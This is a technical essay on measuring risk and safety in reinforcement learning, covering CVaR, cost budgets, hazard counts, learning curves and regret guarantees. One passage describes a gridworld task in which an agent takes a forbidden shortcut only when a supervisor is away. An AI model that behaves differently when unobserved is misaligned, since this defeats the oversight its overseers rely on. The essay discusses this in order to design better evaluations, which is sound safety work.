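Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose a score that combines typical performance with consistency. They imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, and suggest that many users would accept a slightly worse breakfast to avoid burnt eggs. The score, called the *lower confidence bound*, is the mean return minus a chosen multiple of the spread. Despite its name, it is not a confidence interval for the mean, and the amount subtracted doesn't shrink towards zero with more episodes.

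They measure spread by the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance between each episode's return and the median return. In one of their simulated walking tasks, with noise added to the robot's actions, this was 0.87 points for policies from an evolutionary algorithm and 119 for policies from SAC, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm.

But it fails on the short route. The median return is 32, and 72.9% of drives return exactly 32, so more than half of the distances from the median are zero. The median absolute deviation is therefore zero, and the lower confidence bound equals the mean, 20.4, whatever multiple the evaluator chooses. The breakfast robot would have the same problem if all its good breakfasts were equally good. Flageat and colleagues chose this measure because a few outliers hardly affect it when there are not many episodes. That helps if the outliers are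 measurement errors, but here they are the crashes.

They also report results with two other measures of spread, the interquartile range and the standard deviation. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is 42 on the short route. It would fall to zero if the crash risk per cell fell from 10% to 9%, because the overall crash rate would drop below 25%. The standard deviation does take account of crashes. It is 19.1 on the short route, so the detour has the better score for any multiple above about one third.

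However, the standard deviation also counts good surprises as risk. Suppose the detour paid an extra 100 points on a random tenth of trips. No trip would be worse, and the mean would rise from 14 to 24, but the standard deviation would rise from 0 to 30. The mean minus one standard deviation would therefore fall from 14 to −6, so this score violates monotonicity. *Optimization of Risk Measures* raises a similar objection to scores based on the mean and variance.

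### The level decides the ranking

Percentiles and CVaR both need a level, and the level chosen can determine which route looks better. The detour scores 14 on both measures at every level.

| Level | Short route's percentile | Short route's CVaR | Better by percentile | Better by CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −12 | −12.0 | Detour | Detour |
| 10% | −11 | −11.8 | Detour | Detour |
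| 20% | −10 | −11.3 | Detour | Detour |
| 30% | 32 | −6.8 | Short route | Detour |
| 50% | 32 | 8.7 | Short route | Detour |
| 70% | 32 | 15.4 | Short route | Short route |
| 100% | 32 | 20.4 | Short route | Short route |

The percentile switches abruptly at 27.1%, the crash rate. CVaR changes gradually because each increase in the level adds successful drives to the average. Above 27.1%, the short route's CVaR is 32 − 11.634/α, which equals 14 when α is about 65%. At 100%, CVaR is the mean.

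The ranking can change more than once as the CVaR level rises. In the example from Mirzanejad and colleagues, the aggressive plan has the better CVaR at levels below about 1.1% because its disaster is slightly milder. The cautious plan is better between about 1.1% and 63.5%, and above that the aggressive plan is better again because its mean is higher. These thresholds are calculated from their payoffs.

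CVaR has no standard level. Greenberg and colleagues describe levels of 1% to 5% as common in risk-averse reinforcement learning, Löhr and colleagues use 10%, and Zhang and colleagues use 20%. As with percentiles, the evaluator should fix the level before seeing any results, ideally based on how the system will be used. For example, an operator who can tolerate one bad day in twenty has a reason to look at the worst 5% of days. Very low levels leave few episodes to average, which makes the estimate less precise. Alternatively, the evaluator can publish CVaR at every level as a curve, so that readers can see where the ranking changes.

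### Comparisons that need no level

An option has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to return that amount or less, and for at least one threshold it is less likely. Equivalently, none of its percentiles is lower and at least one is higher. Anyone who prefers more return to less should choose the dominant option, whatever their attitude to risk. For example, a short route with a 5% crash risk in each hazard cell dominates the original short route, which has a 10% risk in each.

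*Second-order stochastic dominance* is a weaker requirement, met when one option's CVaR is at least as high as the other's at every level and higher at some. Every risk-averse or risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser will find the dominant option at least as good. The hypothetical route that returned 20.366 on every drive second-order dominates the short route, because it has the same mean and no spread. It doesn't first-order dominate the short route, which returns 32 on most drives.

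Neither test can rank the short route against the detour. The short route is more likely to return less than zero, but the detour is more likely to return less than 20. The two CVaR curves also cross, at a level of about 65%. At a level of 100%, CVaR is the mean, and as the level approaches zero it becomes the worst case. So neither option can have second-order dominance when one has the higher mean and the other has the better worst case, which is when people most want help comparing them.

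Small details of scoring can also keep either route from dominating the other. The original short route does not dominate the version with twice the crash risk in the first cell, because the more dangerous version returns −12 in only 7.2% of drives, compared with 8.1% for the original. But if a crash subtracted 33 points instead of 8, the short route's mean would be 13.6 and the detour would have second-order dominance. Evaluators would then not need to decide how risk-averse the driver should be.

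### Scoring a forecast of the tail

A developer may want to predict an agent's CVaR before deployment and later check the prediction against what happened. This requires a scoring function, which takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a penalty. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a function that doesn't suit the quantity being forecast can rank a constant guess above an expert's forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. An expert who knew the process that generated the prices always gave the true mean, a second forecaster always said 0.05, and a third always said 5. The second had the lowest average absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97 for the expert, and the third had the lowest relative error. The expert had the lowest squared error, the only one of these scores that the true mean minimises.

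A quantity is *elicitable* if some scoring function has an average penalty that is lowest only at the true value. The mean is elicitable by squared error and the median by absolute error. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that percentiles are elicitable by a weighted absolute error. For the 10th percentile, the penalty per point is nine times as large when a forecast is too high as when it is too low.

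CVaR is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring function always gives the correct CVaR forecast the lowest average penalty. Suppose plan A always returns 0, and plan B returns −10 with probability 5% and 10 otherwise. Both have a 10% CVaR of 0, so if such a scoring function existed, a forecast of 0 would have the lowest average penalty for each plan. If a fair coin decides which plan to follow, the average penalty for any forecast is halfway between its penalties under A and B, so 0 would still have the lowest. But the worst 10% of outcomes now consists of 2.5% at −10 and 7.5% at 0, which gives a CVaR of −2.5, so the forecast with the lowest penalty would be wrong.

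Despite this result, estimating CVaR only requires averaging the worst episodes. The result is also consistent with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, where the best v is the percentile and CVaR is the value of the expression at that v.

Some people nevertheless used the result to argue for VaR and against CVaR. According to *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), that argument no longer holds, because Fissler and Ziegel showed that the two are elicitable as a pair. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) gives their proof, which requires mild conditions on the distributions. In the example above, plans A and B have the same CVaR but different 10th percentiles, 0 and 10, so the coin-toss argument doesn't apply to the pair. Someone who asks for CVaR forecasts should therefore also ask for the percentile and score the two together.

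### Gains outside the tail

Mirzanejad and colleagues object that CVaR is inherently pessimistic because it summarises only the worst outcomes. If a successful drive on the short route returned 100 instead of 32, the 10% CVaR would still be −11.8. They count this as a failure to respect first-order dominance. The failure is mild, because CVaR can rank a dominant option equal to an inferior one but not below it.

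Ignoring good outcomes can do more damage in training. Greenberg and colleagues built a maze in which a short path to the target crosses a guarded zone. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The average loss is only 6.4 points over all crossings, but about 76 in the worst 5% (calculated from their description). The short path has a higher mean return but a lower CVaR than a longer path around the zone.

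The standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst few percent. In this maze, those were episodes in which the agent either met a guard or never reached the target. Episodes that used the long path successfully were too good to be included, so the agent couldn't learn from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. In the extreme case, all the worst episodes have the same return, and learning stops because the standard method weights each episode by how far its return is below the percentile, which is now zero for all of them. Greenberg and colleagues show that if the lowest 25% of returns are identical and the agent learns from the worst 5% of each batch of 400 episodes, the chance of escaping this state within a million training steps is less than one in ten million.

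Their solution is to learn from all the episodes at first, then gradually narrow the focus to the worst ones, while sampling more of the difficult conditions. In their tests, this produced a higher CVaR and a higher mean than the standard method. So the problem was in how the agent learned from the tail, and the experiment doesn't show that CVaR is a bad way to evaluate the finished policy.

For evaluation, the simplest answer to the objection is to report both the mean and the tail. On the grid, choosing the detour lowers the mean return by 6.4 points and raises the return in the worst tenth of drives by 25.8 points. An evaluator could combine the two figures into a weighted average, but would have to choose the weights, and readers who wanted different weights would need the original figures.

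## How should encounters with hazards be counted?

All the measures so far summarise returns, which already include a penalty for danger. On the grid, where each ordinary step deducts 1 point, a crash penalty of 32 is enough to give the detour the higher mean. If someone decided that time was more valuable and raised that deduction to 1.5, the crash penalty would have to exceed 67 to have the same effect (calculated from the route's payoffs), even though the short route would be exactly as dangerous as before.

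OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, describes the same problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. This is true only if the car can still finish its trips after a collision. On the grid, a crash also forfeits the 40 points for arriving, so raising that reward favors the detour, which has the higher mean once the reward reaches 64.

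A separate count of hazard events doesn't depend on how heavily the reward penalizes them. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), a study of planning methods, separately considers the average of the lowest returns and the frequency of catastrophic events. These events differ between test environments and include falling off a cliff and going bankrupt.

An older approach gives the evaluator a second score that the agent never sees. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used it for a series of small grid tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one task, a box blocks the direct path to the goal, and an agent that takes this path pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores. The direct path earns a reward of 45 and a more careful path earns 43, but the hidden score deducts 10 for the cornered box, which leaves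 35 against 43. An evaluator who looked only at reward would pick the wrong policy. However, the hidden score still lets reward offset the harm. If the careful path were more than ten steps longer than the direct one, instead of two, cornering the box would earn the higher hidden score too.

Another of their tasks shows the problem with counting penalties instead of events. A shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on it, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. An agent that takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is away never receives a penalty, although it steps on the tile in half of all episodes. The hidden score deducts 30 points whenever the agent steps on the tile, whether or not the supervisor is present.

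### A budget in place of a price

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose that designers set a limit on danger instead of a price for it. The usual formal model is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step can produce a cost as well as a reward. The agent's problem is then to

maximise mean return, subject to mean total cost ≤ d

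where d is a budget that a person chooses. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also point out that safety requirements usually have a level beyond which further reductions bring no useful benefit, and a budget can mark that level.

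Many algorithms turn the budget back into a penalty, whose weight λ they adjust during training. These Lagrangian methods, such as PPO-Lagrangian, subtract λ × (mean cost − d) from the mean return, raising λ while the agent is over budget and lowering it while the agent is under.

On the grid, suppose we limit the car to an average of one hazard-cell entry per trip. The short route averages 2.71 entries, so the car can't always take it. But it can choose at random, taking the short route on 1/2.71, or 36.9%, of trips. This meets the limit exactly and gives a mean return of 16.3, the highest that any mixture of the two routes can achieve within the limit. The corresponding penalty is about 2.3 points per entry, at which the two routes score equally.

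This car enters all three hazard cells on 30% of its trips, so the 10% CVaR of its cost is 3, three times the budget. This is the correct solution to the problem as stated, so the high tail cost is not due to a training error. An evaluator who cares about the worst trips has to apply the budget to the tail of the cost distribution, which Ray and colleagues note is also possible. If the 10% CVaR of cost had to stay within 1, the car could take the short route on only 3.7% of trips.

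The main objection to cost budgets is that someone still has to write the cost function, which is as easy to get wrong as a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. A rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good argument for general rules, but a weaker one for hazards specific to one place or machine.

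Ray and colleagues also reject specifying safety through risk measures on return, such as CVaR, because these measures mix safety with task performance. This matters little on the grid, where the trips with low returns are the ones that crash. It matters more in Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze, where the episodes with the worst returns included some in which the agent met no guard but never reached the target.

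### What counts as one event?

On the short route, the car enters a hazard cell on every trip and crashes on 27.1% of trips. It averages 2.71 entries per trip because 10% of trips end in the first cell, 9% end in the second and the other 81% reach the third. Counting entries distinguishes the two routes after one trip on each, while counting crashes takes longer. Even after ten trips on the short route, the car still has a 4% chance of not having crashed, which would make the two routes look equally safe.

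This advantage depends on entries predicting harm. A third route might cross six hazard cells, each with a 1% risk of a crash. It would average 5.9 entries per trip, more than twice as many as the short route, but only 5.9% of its trips would end in a crash. An evaluator who counted entries would rank these two routes in the wrong order. Evaluators should therefore check how often entries lead to harm and whether that share is similar across the procedures they compare. If the share differs, they need to count the harm itself or estimate the risk of each kind of entry.

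Counting hazard entries can also show differences that the mean return does not. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) tested planners for agents that are unsure of their own position. In their pursuit task, each step in a danger zone gains 10 points with probability 90% and loses 90 points otherwise, so its mean reward is zero. The standard planner POMCPOW, which evaluates steps by their mean reward, had no reason to avoid the zone. It spent an average of 4.03 steps there per episode, or about 0.4 expected large losses. The modified version, which averages the reward over the worst 10% of positions the agent might be in, spent 0.04 steps there. Both versions finished the task in all 500 episodes.

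An evaluation can count only the first event, every separate event or every step that an event lasts. Suppose a robot drives into a hazard and stays there for 50 steps. Counting entries or unsafe episodes gives 1, but the default cost in Safety Gym is 1 for every unsafe step, which gives 50. Counting steps suits harm that builds up over time, such as overheating. Counting the first event is enough for a collision that can't happen twice.

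Even similar studies count hazards differently. In Safety Gym, a robot can violate several rules at once, for example by touching a fragile object while inside a dangerous area. Ray and colleagues' experiments count that step as 1, while Tetteh and Fleming, using a later version of the same tasks, count each violation, for a total of 2. The same budget is therefore stricter in the later study. Pariente and Indelman report "danger encounters" for all four of their environments, but these are collisions in some environments and steps in a danger zone in others, so the numbers can't be meaningfully compared between environments.

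A count also leaves out severity. If every unsafe step adds 1 to the count, brushing against a vase counts the same as running into a moving object. For Tetteh and Fleming's walking robots, being slightly over the speed limit counts the same as being far over it. One remedy is a graded signal. In a task from Leike and colleagues, a robot must stay out of the water around an island, and the safety signal is its distance to the nearest water, so an evaluator can see how narrowly the robot avoided it. Another remedy is to keep a separate count for each kind of hazard. Safety Gym provides these counts, but Ray and colleagues combined them in their experiments, which allows fewer broken vases to offset more collisions.

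### Exposure and early endings

A hazard rate is the number of events divided by a measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can change which policy looks better. The table gives several rates for the short route, calculated from the rules of the grid, first with the original 10% crash risk in each hazard cell and then with 20%.

| Rate | 10% risk per cell | 20% risk per cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
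| Entries per trip | 2.71 | 2.44 |
| Entries per 100 steps | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| Crashes per 100 trips | 27.1 | 48.8 |
| Crashes per 100 steps | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Crashes per 100 entries | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Crashes per 100 arrivals | 37.2 | 95.3 |

Doubling the risk lowers the number of entries per trip, because a car that crashes in the first cell never reaches the other two. If every entry caused a crash, the average would fall to 1, the minimum for this route. Harm that ends an episode also stops the count, so an evaluator should report how many episodes ended because of harm.

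Rates per step have a different weakness, because adding safe steps lowers them without making trips safer. If the car drove ten extra steps through safe cells before reaching the hazards, its crashes per 100 steps would drop from 3.9 to 1.6, but it would still crash on 27.1% of trips. A rate per step or per kilometre is useful when the system will run for a fixed time or distance. Crashes per arrival are more informative for a taxi or a delivery robot, which has a certain number of trips to complete.

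Ray and colleagues compare training runs of different lengths by the number of hazards met per step, including those met before the learner has finished learning. They multiply this rate by the average episode length to check it against a budget per episode. With 1,000-step episodes, for example, a budget of 25 corresponds to 0.025 per step.

In survival analysis, "hazard rate" has the narrower meaning of the risk of not surviving each moment, given survival up to then. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) use the term this way in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. On the short route, the rate is 10% in each hazard cell because it is calculated only over cars that are still running. Only 8.1% of all trips end in the third hazard cell because some cars have already crashed before reaching it.

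Pooling episodes with different risks can still mislead. Fedus and colleagues describe a case, due to Sozou, in which each episode has its own constant risk, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k. The share of episodes that survive to time t is 1/(1 + kt), and the hazard rate among the survivors is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.1 per step, the rate starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 after ten steps. It falls because the most dangerous episodes tend to end first, even though no agent has become more careful.

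Most learning algorithms discount later rewards, and Fedus and colleagues also show that a constant risk of not surviving has the same effect. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a risk of about 1% per step. Tetteh and Fleming apply this factor to costs when training one of their algorithms, so a violation 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Their evaluation, however, counts every violation in full.

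When a crash ends the episode, crashing can earn a higher return than driving safely. Suppose trips on the grid had a limit of 100 steps and the car couldn't find its way to the goal. Driving around in safe cells until time ran out would return −100, while crashing in the first hazard cell would return −10. An evaluator who looked only at returns would prefer the crash. Counting crashes as well would reveal the problem.

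### Cost budgets and the tail in trained policies

Tetteh and Fleming set a cost budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, and they call a policy *tail-safe* if the 10% CVaR of its cost is within that budget. None of the earlier results, which covered three navigation tasks, met this standard. The most extreme had a CVaR of 18.2 times the budget, but it comes from a single run.

CPO on *PointGoal1*, the only one of these with a mean cost within budget, had a mean return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms had mean returns above 25. In *PointPush1*, part of a second set of tests, a robot has to push a box to a goal. Two algorithms had mean costs of 8 and 20 on this task, with CVaRs of 76 and 204, and both had a mean return of about zero. These three cases are the only ones in the study's main navigation results with a mean cost within budget, and in all three the robot did almost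 none of its task.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints on *PointGoal1*. They used four kinds of method:

- penalising cost more heavily in states from which the agent was likely to violate a rule
- telling the agent how much of its budget was left
- adjusting the price of cost according to the costs of the ten most recent training episodes
- predicting the distribution of future cost for each action and penalising the tail of that distribution

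As the penalties became stronger, return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130. None of the 17 plotted policies, including one trained without constraints, was tail-safe.

They also varied the number of hazards in *PointGoal1*, training one policy for each setting with an algorithm of their own, called OQ-SAC.

| Hazards | Mean return | Episodes within budget | 10% CVaR of cost |
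| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The policy with two hazards had the largest share of episodes within budget, but its CVaR was nearly three times that of the policy with one hazard. With two hazards, only six of 100 episodes went over budget, but their average cost was at least 177, because the ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162 and the four within budget can account for at most 100 of that. With one hazard, ten episodes went over budget, and their average cost was only 40.9. The share of safe episodes measures how often a policy fails, and the CVaR also reflects how badly, so a report should include both.

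Results were much better for *locomotion*, in which a simulated body has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On *HalfCheetah*, it had a CVaR of 0 and a mean return of 2,868, compared with 597 and 3,255 for SAC-Lagrangian.

The improvement didn't depend on any one technique. OQ-SAC remained tail-safe on two tasks when Tetteh and Fleming removed either of its two main components. Unmodified SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on two other tasks. In a single run on *HalfCheetah* with a training budget of 10 instead of 25, it became tail-safe there too, but its return fell to 1,693.

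Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an algorithm can control the tail when episodes that are both safe and successful are common. In one test on *HalfCheetah*, every OQ-SAC episode stayed within budget, and the median return was 2,931. On the navigation task *PointButton1*, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of these also had a high return. Their suggestion seems plausible, since a running robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down a little, while a navigating robot may have to pass close to hazards to reach its goal.

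The study can't confirm this explanation. Every locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. The comparison of hazard counts is also inconclusive, because it used one training run per setting and none of the policies was tail-safe. Most of the other results come from three runs, and each run's CVaR is an average of only ten episodes, so the margin of error is wide. CPO's mean cost of 19 is an average over three runs, so one of them may have exceeded the budget.

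### Safety bought by doing nothing

A car that never leaves its starting cell has no hazard entries and no crashes, so it does better than the short route on every hazard count and ties with the detour. Any comparison based on hazards alone therefore favours a procedure that does nothing, or one that gives up whenever the task gets difficult.

Ray and colleagues' rule for ranking agents places every agent that meets the cost budget above every agent that doesn't, whatever their returns. With a budget of 25, a motionless robot would rank above one that did its whole task at a mean cost of 26. In their tests on 18 tasks, the Lagrangian versions of two algorithms came close to meeting the budget on average, with excess costs only 2–3% as large as those of an algorithm without constraints, but they earned only 24% and 33% of its return. CPO earned 78% of the return with 59% of the excess cost.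 The rule favours the Lagrangian methods, which is right if the budget is a firm limit, but it ignores how much return they gave up.

Tetteh and Fleming report an extreme case on the locomotion task *Ant*, where the WCSAC algorithm was tail-safe in all three training runs, with a mean CVaR of 4.5, but had a mean return of −683. OQ-SAC was also tail-safe on this task, with a return of 2,656.

A policy that makes no progress on the task isn't necessarily safe, either. On *PointGoal2*, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of about zero and a CVaR of 455, the highest in the first set of tests. A robot that stalled inside a hazard could produce this result, because every step there adds to the cost. In OQ-SAC's highest-cost navigation episodes, at least, violations accumulated over long stretches rather than in one brief accident. If the study had counted entries into hazards instead of steps inside them,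 some of these episodes might have looked fairly safe.

Pariente and Indelman's pushing task has a more gradual trade-off. An agent has to move an object past an obstacle to a goal. The table compares three versions of the POMCPOW planner over 500 episodes each. The last column gives collisions per success, calculated from the other two columns.

| Planner | Collisions per episode | Episodes that reached the goal | Collisions per success |
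| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.79 | 64% | 4.4 |
| CVaR of immediate cost | 1.66 | 33% | 5.0 |
| CVaR of future value | 2.18 | 71% | 3.1 |

Applying CVaR to the immediate cost reduced collisions per episode by about 40% but halved the success rate. Pariente and Indelman explain that the route to the goal passes close to the obstacle, so a planner that avoids any sizeable risk of a collision tends to detour or abandon the push. If the operator repeated each failed attempt until it succeeded, this planner would cause more collisions than the standard one. The planner that applied CVaR to future value had fewer collisions per episode and a higher success rate than the standard one. But with a different base planner, PFT-DPW, the same change increased collisions in the same task from 2.83 to 3.60 per episode and reduced the success rate from 68% to 59%.

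Collisions per success is useful if someone will repeat failed attempts, but it is undefined for a procedure that never succeeds. Another option is to compare hazard rates only between policies with similar returns, as Tetteh and Fleming do when they ask whether a method can control the tail without losing return.

An evaluator can also report the share of episodes that were both safe and successful, which separate averages don't show. If a policy succeeds in half of its episodes and stays within budget in half, it may do both in the same episodes or never do both together. On the grid, 72.9% of trips on the short route arrive without a crash, compared with 100% on the detour and 0% for the parked car.

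Doing nothing is sometimes the right decision, for example when every available route is too dangerous. But it can also do harm, as when the car is carrying medicine that someone needs. Leike and colleagues designed their hidden scores so that an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. In the task with the box, an agent that stood still for the full 100 steps would score −100, while one that pushed the box into the corner would score 35. Whether that ranking is right depends on what happens when nobody completes the task, so the evaluator has to judge it for each application.

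## What do learning curves show that final scores do not?

A hazard count for a finished policy leaves out the hazards the agent met while it was learning. If the agent trained in a simulator, those hazards hurt nobody. But a delivery robot that keeps learning on real streets, or a dosing protocol that improves with each patient, can do harm before it learns a good policy. A learning curve includes this period because it plots performance, or accumulated hazards, against the learner's experience.

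Suppose two learners each make 100 trips on the grid, and both end up always taking the detour. The first learner takes the short route on its first 15 trips, and the second only on its first two. At an average of 2.71 hazard entries per trip, we would expect about 41 entries for the first learner and 5 for the second. Say the first actually has 40 entries and four crashes, and the second has 5 entries and one crash. Testing the final policies would not reveal this difference, because both return 14 on every trip and never enter a hazard cell.

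On a plot of cumulative hazards, the first learner's line climbs to 40 over 15 trips, then stays flat, while the second learner's line levels off at 5 after two trips. The slope is the current hazard rate, and the height is the total so far. A final score measures only the slope at the end. If a learner kept trying the short route on every tenth trip to check whether it had improved, its line would keep rising by about 27 entries per 100 trips.

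The height of the learning curve matters less if the finished policy will run for a long time. The first learner's 35 extra hazard entries happen only during training. A final policy that entered one fewer hazard cell in every 25,000 trips would avoid 40 entries over a million later trips, which more than makes up for those 35.

Cumulative regret is the sum of each episode's shortfall against the best policy for the same environment. Like return, it depends on the crash penalty. With the original penalty of 8 points, the short route has the higher mean return, so each trip on the detour adds about 6.4 points of regret. The first learner's total is 541 and the second's is 624, so the first has lower regret despite eight times as many hazard entries. If a crash subtracted 100 points instead, the detour would be the better route, each trip on the short route would add 18.6 points, and the totals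 would be 278 for the first learner and 37 for the second.

*MC-CPO* (2026), a study of tutoring software, shows how much a method's behavior can differ between training and testing. One of its methods trains without constraints and applies a safety filter only during evaluation. During training, it behaved exactly like an unconstrained learner, violating the constraints in nearly every episode. The study's own method kept violations near zero after an initial period, but its final return was 0.60, compared with 0.999 for the unconstrained learner.

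Benchmarks often rank methods by their final policies alone. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe-learning algorithms and an unconstrained one on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They award a win to the algorithm with the highest final reward among those within the safety limit. One algorithm, P3O, won 8 of the 24 comparisons. Because wins depend only on the final policy, they report violations during training separately.

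### How the total can hide early harm

Even a measure taken during training can leave out the worst part of it. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training periods that exceed the cost limit, but excludes the first 30% of training. On the grid, counting would start at trip 31, and both learners would score zero.

Running averages can bring two learners' curves closer together even when the gap in their total hazard entries stays the same. After 100 trips, the two learners on the grid have averaged 0.40 and 0.05 hazard entries per trip. After 1,000 trips, the averages are 0.040 and 0.005, so the lines almost meet, although the first learner has still entered 35 more hazard cells. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies environments that change during training, plots a cumulative average. Its curves are clearly apart early in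 training and closer later, which fits its conclusion that the methods differed less later on but doesn't show that the gap in total violations closed. The study also plots a rolling rate over recent steps, which shows bursts of violations when the agent meets unfamiliar conditions.

A budget can also let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up each episode's cost minus the budget and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. With a budget of one hazard entry per trip, the first learner's 40 entries over 100 trips are well below the 100 allowed, so its cumulative violation is zero. If we instead add up only the excess on trips that go over budget, the first learner has a violation of 25 and the second has 3. The cancelling version suits a resource such as fuel, where a saving on one trip can offset overuse on another,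 but it doesn't suit injuries.

### Guarantees about learning

Theorists try to prove limits on how badly a learner can do. A guarantee about final performance promises that the learner will end up with a good policy, but allows any amount of harm before then. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compare two guarantees that cover the learning period as well. They start from the gap Δ between the best policy's mean return and the mean return of the policy used in a given episode:

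- A *PAC* guarantee (for "probably approximately correct") limits the number of poor episodes, meaning those with Δ above a chosen margin ε. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure.
- A regret guarantee limits the sum of Δ over the first T episodes, either on average or with high probability.

Suppose two protocols each treat 100 patients, one per episode. The first falls 20 points short of optimal with five patients and is optimal with the rest, while the second falls one point short with everyone. Both have a total regret of 100. If an episode counts as poor when it falls more than 2 points short, the first protocol has five poor episodes and the second has none. If the margin is half a point instead, the first still has five, but the second has 100. Dann and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which total regret can't distinguish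 occasional severe complications from frequent minor side effects.

A good regret guarantee also allows severe mistakes to continue forever, as long as they become rarer. In many learning problems, the best achievable regret grows as the square root of T. A protocol that gave the worst treatment to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best treatment to everyone else, would achieve this rate. It would mistreat 100 of the first 10,000 patients and 1,000 of the first million.

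PAC guarantees have the opposite weakness, because a learner can stop improving once it is within the margin and may then fall slightly short in every later episode. Dann and colleagues also prove that, for a small enough margin, no algorithm can guarantee both a finite limit on the number of poor episodes and an average regret per episode that shrinks to zero on every problem, even if the problems have only two options. To limit poor episodes, a learner must eventually stop trying the option that looks worse. If early results were misleading, it then loses some reward in every later episode.

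They therefore propose a stronger guarantee, *Uniform-PAC*, which limits the number of poor episodes for every margin at once. A learner that meets this guarantee converges to the best policy with high probability, and they give an algorithm that meets it. But all these guarantees are about mean return within an episode. On the grid with its original payoffs, a learner that took the short route from the first trip would have no regret and no poor episodes, although it would crash on 27.1% of trips.

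Other guarantees limit violations directly. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner may break its limits during an initial estimation phase, but with high probability it uses only safe policies afterwards. The total violation is then at most the length of that phase multiplied by the largest possible violation per episode, however long the learner runs. A plot of cumulative violation rises during the initial phase and then stays flat. Here too, a "safe" policy keeps its expected costs within their limits, but individual episodes can still exceed them.

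Average regret can also hide bad runs. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. The best algorithms have an expected regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. Fan and Glynn prove that algorithms optimised this way must have a very heavy-tailed distribution of regret, with a few runs going far worse than the average. The best algorithm by average regret is therefore a poor choice for someone who will run it only once. More exploration makes the tail lighter.

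### Traps

Regret guarantees usually assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. A *trap* is an action whose consequences nobody can undo. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two possible worlds in which the agent's first move sends it to heaven or hell forever. The move that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no policy has low regret in both.

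Suppose a car has 100 trips to make and comes to a junction between two unmarked roads. One road lets it make all its trips at 14 points each, while the other destroys it immediately, for a total of zero. A car that turns left with probability p has an expected regret of 1,400 × (1 − p) if the left road is safe and 1,400 × p if the right road is safe. One of these is always at least 700. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the car has nothing to learn from before it chooses.

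The post explains that low regret is achievable when no short series of mistakes does too much damage, for example when the agent can always get from any situation to any other. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying everything, which is a bad idea when some mistakes are irreparable. They prove that, in general, a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it constantly asks a mentor what to do.

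Irreversible harm also changes how the evaluator should combine results across steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) distinguishes the total amount of irreversible damage, which is a sum, from the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of the chances of surviving each step. If the risk shrinks over time, the sum may look acceptable even when the chance of survival is low. For example, if the risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on, the average risk over 99 steps is about 4%, but the chance of surviving all 99 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100, or 1%.

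If a crash destroyed the car, the first learner on the grid could crash only once, not four times. It would have a 99% chance of losing its car during its 15 trips on the short route, compared with 47% for the second learner's two trips. The first learner would be about twice as likely to destroy its car, although it crashes eight times as often in a simulator that restarts the agent after each crash. When harm is irreversible, an evaluator should therefore repeat the learning process many times and report the share of runs that end in catastrophe.

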